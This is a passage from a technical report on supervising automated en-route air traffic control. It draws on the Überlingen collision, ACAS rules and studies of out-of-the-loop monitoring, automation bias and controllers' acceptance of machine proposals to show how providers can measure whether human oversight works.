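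The en-route systems in the study that warned earliest were designed to do so within the last two minutes before a loss of separation, and others warned only in the last minute. Aveneau and colleagues describe a "conservative" strategy, in which the software warns of any expected infringement and produces some unnecessary alerts, and a "liberal" one, in which it warns only of major infringements. A Level 3A alert two and a half minutes ahead would have to rely on a longer prediction than any of these systems used, so it would probably produce more false alarms, each of which would take up some of the controller's time.

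Late alerts also bring the controller into conflict with the aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment. In the head-on case, if the alert comes 26 seconds before the minimum, the controller's instruction goes out about 35 seconds before the collision, which is about when the equipment starts issuing instructions to the pilot.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154M passenger plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after the controller and the collision-avoidance equipment had given one of the crews opposite orders. All 71 people on board the two planes died. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for both flights.

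Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest in a lounge, as was usual when traffic was light. BFU found that management had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller handled all of Zurich's airspace and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, moving between two workstations with separate radio frequencies.

Technicians working on the centre's systems at the same time had put the radar display into a fallback mode, which raised the minimum horizontal separation from 5 to 7 miles and disabled the visual conflict alert. The controller knew about the larger minimum but not about the missing alert. The main telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also off, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus.

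When the Tupolev's crew first called Zurich, more than five minutes before the collision, both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and 64 miles apart on crossing tracks. The controller did not notice the conflict.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 128 | The conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, whose controllers then try eleven times to telephone Zurich |
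| 21:33:49 | 103 | Last moment at which an instruction for a normal descent would have preserved separation |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | The equipment in both cockpits warns of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The equipment tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev's crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:00 | 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich; nobody hears it |
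| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | The equipment tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent; the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | The equipment tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The missing visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. According to the BFU, the controller would then have had about 45 seconds to order a normal descent and preserve separation. The controller gave the instruction a minute too late to do this.

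The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction was still early enough to have prevented the collision if the collision-avoidance equipment had not reacted. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the equipment's first orders would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. Instead, the combination of the controller's instruction and the equipment's orders led both aircraft to descend.

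The Boeing's crew followed the equipment. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the equipment was instructing them to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's operations manual supported that answer, because it treated controllers' instructions as the more important protection and the equipment as an addition. International guidance was also unclear. One technical annex warned against manoeuvring opposite to the equipment's instruction, while the procedures for pilots let them use their own judgement. The manufacturer's guide called the equipment a backup to air traffic control. But the Boeing operator's training programme drew on an American circular that described the procedure unambiguously.

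The controller could not see that the two authorities had diverged. The radar picture updated every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved, and turned back to the Airbus. According to the BFU, even a controller who had noticed both descents might not have found an instruction to prevent the collision in the time left.

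This danger could arise in a different form in a Level 2B sector. If the machine moves one aircraft while the controller, who has not yet seen that instruction, moves the other, the two instructions can cancel each other out even if each is reasonable on its own. The controller and the machine each need to receive the other's instructions immediately, and the system must have a rule for which instruction stands.

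### Who now has the last word

Both aircraft carried TCAS II, a type of what international standards call an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). The system first issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to look for another aircraft. It then issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate by data link so that the pilots receive complementary instructions.

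The crews at Überlingen were divided over whether to follow the resolution advisory or the controller. CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of an EU rule, now requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. If the advisory makes them depart from an instruction, they must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows.

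Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from any others its manoeuvre affects as soon as it leaves its cleared path to follow the advisory, even if the controller doesn't yet know. The controller resumes that responsibility only after acknowledging that the crew has returned to the previous clearance, or is returning to it and has accepted a new one, so a "clear of conflict" report alone is not enough.

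During those seconds, the controller has no final authority over the aircraft's path. The machine's order prevails unless the pilot departs from it under a narrow safety exception.

### Should authority pass to the machine when time is short?

BFU's reasoning about the cockpit can also apply to the control room. The investigators accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but wrote that the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Consulting the controller would use up the time in which the manoeuvre could work. On this view, once the time left falls below some limit, human override lowers safety and the machine should have the authority.

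The controller's override can do more harm than good even if the machine sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the machine gets one decision in 1,000 wrong and the controller corrects half of those errors, or one in every 2,000 decisions. If the controller also spoils more than about one in 2,000 of the right decisions, and each spoiled decision does as much harm as a correction prevents, the override does more harm than it prevents. As time runs short, the controller corrects fewer errors but has at least as many chances to spoil a right decision.

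NASA researchers made a related case in the early 2000s for their Advanced Airspace Concept. In traffic too dense for controllers to separate manually, ground computers would send conflict-free flight paths directly to aircraft. A separate automated system would handle conflicts only a few minutes away.

Supporters of human authority can reply that collision avoidance is a much smaller job. Resolution advisories concern only vertical movement and aim for a gap of 300 to 700 feet, as the reference article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* explains, and they leave the controller to restore normal separation. They are also rare, since Aveneau and colleagues calculated from recorded data that a civil aircraft received one about every 1,365 flight hours, excluding deliberate encounters such as military interceptions. The machine in the sector above makes 180 decisions an hour, and each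 affects where the aircraft will be when it meets later traffic.

Collision-avoidance equipment has also been in service for a long time, with TCAS required in the United States since 1993 and in Europe since 2000. A review by Katz (2025) lists TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, among the systems that regulators have validated and accepted. Even so, EASA needed a separate rulemaking task, carried out with the American regulator and EUROCONTROL's specialists, to allow aeroplanes to carry one version of ACAS X in place of the existing logic. No machine that controls en-route traffic by itself has a comparable record.

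The equipment is still fallible after years of service. The recorded data included six cases in which faulty aircraft on the ground triggered advisories aboard aircraft on final approach. In incidents with no ground alert, pilots did not respond to about a fifth of the advisories. But long use has let investigators find such faults and measure how people respond, which nobody can yet do for a new Level 3A system.

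These replies weaken the analogy but do not give the controller any more time. The complexity of traffic control does not make a controller more useful when 20 seconds remain. The better objection is that the limit should come later than the end of the 88-second budget, close to the point at which the collision-avoidance equipment takes over. In the head-on case, an instruction that starts a minute before the collision is too late for an ordinary descent to preserve the separation minimum. But the aircraft still has about 42 seconds to move once the pilot responds, and can gain some 700 feet of vertical separation. Removing the controller's authority as soon as the budget runs out would give up that chance.

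The source of the error also matters. ACAS works independently of equipment on the ground, so at Überlingen the pilots could have relied on a machine that had no part in the controller's mistake. A Level 3A system that has ordered a wrong turn because of bad data lacks that independence, and if it is given sole authority as time runs out, its instructions will still be based on the bad data. Where the controller has too little time to override, the provider needs a second system with its own source of data, or has to make the first one act earlier.

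## Testing whether the controller notices a wrong decision

If the system turns aircraft B the wrong way, the controller has about six minutes to notice and judge the error, but can do so only if they look at B and remember where it should be going. People who supervise automation tend to do less of both. Researchers call a supervisor "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what the system is doing and why.

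### How a supervisor loses track of the traffic

IFATCA's criticism of the "left-over" strategy drew on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about automated process plants. Bainbridge considered monitoring impossible for the operator when the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account. The operator can't check such decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

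According to Bainbridge, operators remember the results of their own predictions and decisions about a process, not the raw data. This knowledge takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. If the system resolves the conflicts, the controller makes fewer predictions and so remembers less about the traffic, even with the same display.

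Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested people on a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that applies coded rules. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing, or from working out a decision to watching one being made.

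Expectations also affect where a supervisor looks. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes models of monitoring in which people look at information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. If the system makes 180 decisions an hour and gets one in 1,000 wrong, a controller who checks them all will find an error about every five and a half hours. At one in 10,000, it takes about 56 hours. Nearly every check confirms that the system was right, so the controller learns that skipping checks has no visible consequences.

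Less frequent checks delay detection. If the controller looks at each aircraft every 30 seconds, the average wait before the next look at B is 15 seconds, compared with 90 seconds if the controller looks every three minutes. A controller who doesn't remember B's intended path may also see nothing odd in a 5-degree turn. If it takes a second look to notice the change, the average delay at the slower rate is four and a half minutes, most of the six minutes available.

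Bainbridge also cites laboratory research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. This limit applies more to a quiet Level 3A sector than to a busy 2B one, where the controller is also handling live traffic. But being busy does not solve the problem. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for their own task, but may be as poor as any other monitor at noticing changes elsewhere, which in a 2B sector means changes in the aircraft that the machine is handling.

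A controller can reasonably check a more reliable system less often. Suppose the system's error rate falls from one in 1,000 decisions to one in 10,000, and the share of errors the controller catches falls from 50 to 20 per cent. Uncaught errors then fall from one in 2,000 decisions to one in 12,500, so the sector is safer even though the controller is a worse monitor. But a safety case that still assumed a 50 per cent catch rate would overstate the protection, because it would put uncaught errors at one in 20,000 decisions. The provider therefore has to measure the catch rate again whenever the system improves.

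### Controllers who monitor instead of controlling

Metzger and Parasuraman tested this on air traffic controllers in 2001. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), an unsigned summary of their paper, describes the experiment. The setting was Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots keep their own aircraft apart while the controller watched. Fourteen certified controllers (the paper's abstract gives 18) worked simulated traffic averaging 11 or 17 aircraft. In one condition they detected conflicts and issued instructions to resolve them. In the other they only clicked a button when they saw a conflict. Both conditions used the same traffic, but the researchers rotated the sector and changed the call signs.

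Controllers detected conflicts 251 seconds ahead on average when they were in control, and 197 seconds ahead when they were monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by 118 seconds in heavy traffic but caused no delay in moderate traffic. In the earlier head-on example, the controller had only 32 seconds to spare, so a 118-second delay would leave too little time for an ordinary descent to preserve separation. In the case of aircraft B, about four of the six minutes would remain.

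Monitoring made controllers slower but did not significantly change how many potential conflicts they missed, so a trial that counts only whether controllers detect a conflict could overlook a delay of two minutes. They missed 65 per cent of potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 per cent in moderate traffic. The high rate in heavy traffic is a reason not to treat manual control as a perfect standard.

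Willems and Truitt had earlier made a similar comparison for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (1999). Controllers from several American centres learned an invented en-route sector in four 40-minute practice sessions. They then worked four half-hour scenarios, covering active control and monitoring in moderate and high traffic. To measure situation awareness, Willems and Truitt timed the controllers' answers to questions about the traffic. Under active control, the amount of traffic made no difference to the answers. Under monitoring, awareness was lower overall and dropped sharply in high traffic. Controllers also placed fewer aircraft correctly when reconstructing the last display from memory.

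The agreement between the two experiments matters because they measured different things. In both, monitoring did the most harm in heavy traffic, which is when a provider has most reason to hand work to a machine. But the controllers in both experiments were watching aircraft that separated themselves, not a system that issued instructions, and they had no conflicts of their own to resolve while monitoring. A controller at Level 2B would be somewhere between the two conditions the experiments compared, so the measured differences are not direct estimates for 2B.

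In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an automated aid that helped with conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with the aid when it was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting one particular conflict without the aid. The aid only supported the controllers' decisions, as a Level 1 system would, but it still made this failure harder to notice.

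### Whether failures cost more at higher levels

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments on what people lose as automation takes over more of a task. They divided tasks into the same four stages as EASA's comparison of levels. Automation has a higher degree when it does more at a given stage or reaches later stages. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the meta-analysis, workload fell and routine performance improved as the degree rose, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm from a failure increased when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that helps while it stands, but does more damage when it falls if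 it is taller.

A Level 1A system that supports the analysis of conflicts falls below this boundary. Levels 2B and 3A are both above it because the system selects the instruction and sends it. Level 3A is more automated than 2B because it leaves the controller less of the work, so on this account controllers would respond worst to failures at 3A. But the 2014 meta-analysis predates EASA's levels, so it can't show how much worse 3A would be than 2B.

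Griffiths and colleagues tested the prediction on 204 students in a simulated sector. Half of them had software that highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths and left them to decide which pairs were in conflict. The others had software that resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. In both groups the software dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts and failed on the same six. As predicted, students whose software normally resolved conflicts took longer than the other group to fix the ones it missed, by 12.1 seconds. Contrary to the prediction, they fixed about as many of them and raised fewer false alarms.

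The software in this experiment failed on one conflict in five, so the students had good reason to keep checking it. An operational system would fail much less often, which could make its supervisors less attentive. The students were also less likely to fix a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them. This fits poorly with the theory that supervisors miss failures because they have too little to do. At Level 2B, controllers may be more likely to miss failures because they are busy with their own traffic than because they are bored.

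Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found exceptions to the general pattern and that other researchers have criticised the idea of a critical boundary. An experiment by the same research group gives one reason for doubt. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants a highlighter that marked conflicts and near-misses, a resolver that resolved conflicts, or both, and made the automation fail once. The table compares each group with those who had only the resolver.

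| Equipment | What failed | Result compared with a failed resolver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighter and resolver | Resolver | Detected 23.6 seconds sooner; 8 percentage points fewer participants missed it |
| Highlighter and resolver | Both | 15 percentage points more missed it |
| Highlighter only | Highlighter | 42 percentage points more missed it |

Participants missed the highlighter's failure most often, even though it had the lower degree of automation, so how well they coped with a failure did not depend on the degree of automation alone. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to direct their attention. A tool can thus determine which conflicts a controller sees even if it doesn't choose or send anything. A safety manager therefore needs to know what the controller uses to decide where to look, as well as how much the system decides.

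### Newer studies of controllers

Recent studies with eye tracking and brain measures have added detail, but they only partly confirm the older results. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the supervision of an automated sector. Twenty professional controllers in Toulouse worked dense en-route traffic for 24 minutes, and 17 of them produced usable data. For the first eight minutes they had advanced tools, including one that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds. For the next eight they had roughly the equipment in use today. For the last eight the advanced tools returned with faults, and the conflict resolver sometimes marked aircraft as managed without resolving the conflict.

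Borghini and colleagues found no significant difference between the three phases in the controllers' performance, their self-ratings, experts' ratings or a combined measure of brain activity. This offers limited reassurance, because the performance score did not include how long a controller took to notice that a "managed" conflict was still there. It combined the ratings with how quickly controllers answered a pop-up question about their own work. With 17 people and eight-minute phases, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

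Eye tracking shows more directly how a person overlooks a conflict. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, had 24 novices control simulated traffic without automation. The researchers examined two conflicts closely. In the simpler one, participants who failed to resolve it had spent less time looking at the aircraft involved and did not intervene. In the harder one, which involved three aircraft, those who failed had looked for a long time but did too little to correct the flight paths. Spending little time looking at the aircraft can therefore indicate that someone has not noticed a conflict, but looking for a long time does not show that they understand it or can resolve it.

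Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, studied why controllers fail to detect warnings. They found distinct gaze patterns for different kinds of failure, and a statistical model trained on those patterns distinguished four types of detection with 80 per cent precision. They also found that continuous warnings made controllers less aware of the warnings themselves but better able to predict what would happen next. A system might use such gaze patterns to prompt a controller who has overlooked an alert, but only if the system generated an alert in the first place.

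Some European developers still leave conflict resolution to the controller. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant that takes over only non-critical tasks. It leaves separation entirely to the controller, who might otherwise fall out of the loop. The paper reports a design developed in workshops with controllers and does not measure performance.

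Of the recent experiments, the one by Griffiths and colleagues supports the older findings most clearly, but its participants were students. The experiment with professionals did not measure the delay that matters most. A provider planning to introduce a 2B system can therefore use the older results to predict trouble with heavy traffic and late detection, but it needs to measure the size of the problem itself.

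### What an alert at Level 3A can miss

At Level 3A, EASA makes the controller's override depend on an alert, so the controller becomes what Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call a manager of exceptions. This is consistent with Bainbridge's conclusion that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare errors because a person can't watch closely for them. But Bainbridge also asked who notices when the alarm itself isn't working. At Überlingen, the controller did not know that the visual conflict alert was off, so he could not know that the lack of an alert was weaker evidence than usual that there was no conflict.

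Simple checks can detect some failures without any judgement about the traffic, such as the software stopping, the radar feed dropping out, or a pilot not acknowledging a message. They would miss the wrong turn for aircraft B, because the system sends a correctly worded instruction, the pilot follows it, and only the direction is wrong. An alert can catch that error only if something independently works out where the aircraft will pass.

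A system can also hide an error by correcting for its effects. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Suppose the system underestimates aircraft A's speed, so A is repeatedly further ahead than predicted. The system might turn B by another 3 degrees, and then another 3. Each instruction looks like routine fine-tuning to the controller, and the fault becomes visible only when there is no room for another correction. An alert that counted repeated corrections to the same pair of aircraft might reveal the problem earlier.

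An alert that uses the same data as the system can fail to sound when one based on radar tracks would, as in the earlier case of the wrong speed for A. The next table compares the two types of alert on this and other errors.

| Error | Alert based on the system's data and predictions | Alert based on radar tracks |
|---|---|---|
| The system has too low a speed for A | Silent | Sounds when the projected tracks come too close |
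| The system expects B to climb faster than it can | Silent if it uses the same climb prediction | Sounds late, when the slow climb leaves B too close to A |
| The radar gives a wrong position for A | Silent | Silent |
| The system stops sending instructions | Sounds only if a separate check is still running | Sounds when a conflict comes close enough |

The third row shows that separate software isn't necessarily independent. Two programs from different suppliers will both miss the error if they take A's position from the same faulty radar. One of them would need another source to catch it, such as the position the aircraft broadcasts. The safety manager therefore has to trace each alert back to its data as well as check that someone else wrote the code.

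Even a small overlap between the data used by the system and the data used by the alert can matter. Suppose the system makes one wrong decision in 10,000 and the alert catches 99 per cent of them, whatever their cause. An error then passes without an alert once in a million decisions, or about every 5,600 hours in a sector with 180 decisions an hour. If one wrong decision in ten instead comes from data that the alert shares, and the alert misses all of these but still catches 99 per cent of the rest, an error passes without an alert about every 510 hours, eleven times as often.

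The experiment by Bowden and colleagues suggests that such a shared failure also weakens the human check. When the highlighter still worked, it helped participants notice that the resolver had failed. When both failed together, more participants missed the conflict than in the group that had never had a highlighter. If controllers react to a 3A alert in the same way, they will look less carefully at traffic that has not triggered an alert. A safety case that treats the alert and the controller's own watch as independent barriers would then overstate the protection they provide.

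A radar-based alert that is independent of the system's flight plans also produces more false alarms. Without data on an aircraft's planned turns and climbs, it can only project the aircraft's current motion forward. The further ahead it projects, the more often it gives a false alarm, because some aircraft will turn or level off before they come close. Adding the flight plans removes many of these false alarms, but errors in the plans can then affect the alert too. A provider could use both kinds of alert, with different sounds or symbols so that the controller can tell which one detected the problem. It would then have to check that the additional warnings do not make controllers less attentive to each one.

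An alert alone therefore can't make up for a controller's lack of attention to plausible errors. At 3A, the controller's override protects against a particular kind of error only if the applicant can show that something independent detects it in time, or if the controller happens to notice it without an alert and the system still accepts an override.

### Signs that controllers have stopped noticing

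The clearest sign is a growing delay between when a problem becomes visible on the display and when the controller first responds. A provider can measure this delay in a simulator, once with the controller handling the traffic and once with the system handling it. It should report the averages separately for light and heavy traffic, because Metzger and Parasuraman found the delay only in heavy traffic. The slowest responses also matter, because they leave the aircraft the least time.

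Eye tracking can show that a controller has stopped looking at the aircraft the machine handles, but general measures are not enough. Willems and Truitt found no change in the number or length of controllers' glances even though their awareness had fallen, but the order in which they looked at things changed. A more useful measure would be the time since the controller last looked at each aircraft, reported separately for the controller's own traffic and the machine's. If the gap is two minutes for the machine's aircraft and 20 seconds for the others, the controller is in practice supervising only part of the sector.

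Researchers can also stop the simulation, hide the traffic and ask controllers about it. *The Effect of Active and Passive Control on Air Traffic Controller Dynamic Memory* (Rantanen, 1993) used this method in approach-control scenarios to compare memory under manual and automated control. In the 2001 experiment, controllers correctly recalled only 17 per cent of altitudes even in active control, against 6 per cent when monitoring, and the difference was only marginally significant. A low score under automation therefore doesn't prove that automation caused it, and researchers should compare each controller's score with the same controller's score under manual control.

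The questions should also cover what the system is doing. Asking which way the system last turned B, and which aircraft the turn was meant to avoid, tests whether the controller could recognise the turn as wrong, while asking for B's level tests whether the controller remembers a number. A controller who can't answer may still find the information on the display, but that takes some of the time available for an override.

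Controllers' own impressions are a poor substitute for these measurements. In the experiment by Willems and Truitt, controllers reported that monitoring lowered their workload and did not reduce their situation awareness, but their answers and their memory of the display were worse. A provider that relied on questionnaires would have concluded that monitoring made the job easier without reducing situation awareness.

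## Testing whether the controller judges the machine's proposals independently

A controller who notices that aircraft B is turning right still has to recognise that the turn is wrong. The system is usually correct, so a sensible controller gives its choice some weight. But the power to override adds no protection if the controller simply adopts the system's choice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

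### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, for example when a controller at Level 1B sends B the recommended right turn. In an error of omission, a person fails to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it, for example when a controller leaves two converging aircraft alone because the conflict list is empty.

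In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both errors. They had 80 students fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), when the aid failed, the students using it responded far less often than those who relied solely on the flight instruments. The aided students could see the same instruments in addition to the aid.

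Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues they expected but that had not been there. A controller who says after an incident that the display confirmed the system's choice may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

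In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such studies and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice or training can't eliminate it. They also found that complacency, the related failure to monitor closely enough, arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they do for a controller at Level 2B.

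Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. They also found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make either error. A second controller in the sector is therefore not automatically an independent check, since both may look at the same output and be reassured by it.

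Level 2B blurs the distinction between commission and omission errors, because the system has already sent the wrong turn instruction and the controller accepts it by doing nothing. If failing to reverse a wrong instruction is psychologically closer to an omission, training that reduces commission errors may not prevent it. A provider that relies on such training at Level 2B would need to show that controllers intervene more often after it.

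### How far wrong AI advice sways experts

In medicine, researchers can test whether people judge a machine's suggestions independently by comparing each judgement with a known answer. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists did much better, but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

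Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

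Dratsch and colleagues looked at cases where the advice was wrong, while the 7 per cent figure covers only correct judgements that wrong advice reversed. If the machine rarely fails, a figure like the second can be low even when the risk is high each time it does.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far advice shifts an answer that the expert doesn't give up entirely. One common measure is the weight of advice:

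*W* = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight *W* of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Suppose a controller would turn B left by 8 degrees, which would leave 8.9 miles between the aircraft. The system proposes 2 degrees, which would leave only 4.4 miles, less than the minimum. The controller settles on 5 degrees, so *W* is 0.5 and the gap is 6.7 miles. A trial would record this as a rejected proposal and a safe outcome, although the bad advice reduced the gap by more than 2 miles. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

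Under time pressure, the pathologists relied more on the AI and made larger errors when they wrongly followed it, but they did not reverse correct judgements more often. Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite disagree about whether people rely on automation more or less when time is short, so a provider can't assume how time pressure will affect its own controllers.

The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people correct a machine. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. They were less likely to correct a wrong figure when doing so took extra effort or when they had favourable attitudes to AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At Level 2B, agreeing takes no effort, but to disagree the controller must replace an instruction that the pilot already has.

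### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

People can also err by rejecting good output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with its own wrong judgement.

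The European research project MUFASA tested how readily air traffic controllers reject good advice (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*). Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, a few of them still trainees, first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. About three weeks later, the researchers gave them what looked like automated advice. Half of the proposals were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable solutions. The researchers rotated the airspace and renamed its entry and exit points, and the controllers later reported that they had not recognised their own work.

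| Proposals | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 65.8% |
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% |
| A colleague's solution | 56.6% |
| In complex traffic | 74.6% |
| In simple traffic | 57.0% |

The controllers thus rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions. They may have been prejudiced against machines in general, or they may solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested both explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015).

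The evidence for inconsistency was stronger. When the same conflict came up four times, controllers tended to keep the same broad approach, such as passing behind the other aircraft, but varied which aircraft they turned and in which direction. A controller who rejects a replay may therefore only be choosing another way to get the same crossing. Telling controllers that the advice came from a colleague instead of a machine made no visible difference to acceptance, although they rated the supposed human's solutions as slightly safer. But only five controllers took part in that comparison, and they accepted 19 of 20 proposals, which left almost no room for a difference to appear.

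Those 19 acceptances are also weak evidence of agreement, because some participants said they had accepted proposals they disagreed with. One explained that there had been no reason to distrust the proposals. The Irish controllers rejected a third of the proposals and the experienced Swedish controllers rejected one proposal, but both groups saw only safe solutions, so neither trial shows what they would have done with an unsafe one.

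The higher acceptance in complex traffic is equally ambiguous. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may have stopped evaluating the proposals fully. They may also have had more reason to accept workable proposals when they were busy. Only a test that mixes right and wrong proposals could distinguish these explanations.

MUFASA also tested a change similar to the step from Level 2A to 2B. In some runs the system acted only if the controller consented within 15 seconds, and in others it acted after 15 seconds unless the controller refused. Westin found no difference in the results, mainly because controllers nearly always answered before the time ran out. This is mildly encouraging for a 2B design that holds each instruction for a few seconds. But in MUFASA a pop-up window and a beep prompted controllers to answer each proposal, whereas a 2B system may send its instructions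 without prompting anyone.

### Why an acceptance rate proves so little

Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and three controllers each accept 90 of them.

| How the controller decides | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every proposal correctly | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects one in ten without looking | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
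| Rejects unfamiliar solutions, and every wrong proposal looks familiar | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

All three controllers accept 90 per cent of the proposals. The one who judges correctly stops every error. The one who rejects at random stops one error and discards nine good solutions, and the one who goes by familiarity stops no errors.

The controller's acceptance rate is (1 − *e*)*r* + *ew*, where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *r* is the share of right proposals the controller accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong proposals the controller accepts. A single measured rate isn't enough to work out both *r* and *w*, and it is even less informative when the machine is rarely wrong. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and the controller accepts 90 per cent of the right ones, the overall rate is 89.9 per cent if the controller rejects every wrong proposal and 90.0 per cent if the controller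 accepts them all.

The difference *r* − *w* is more informative. It is 1 for the controller who judges correctly, 0 for the one who rejects at random and about −0.11 for the one who goes by familiarity. In MUFASA, *r* was about 0.66, so a controller who rejected proposals at random at the same rate would have caught 34 per cent of any wrong ones. If a provider reports a catch rate without the rate of false rejections, the catch rate may therefore reflect a general reluctance to accept proposals.

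JARVIS, one of the SESAR projects still developing such assistants, has tested a digital assistant for conflict resolution in a simulation in France, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. A trial of this kind can measure *w* directly if it includes planted wrong proposals.

### Matching the controller's style

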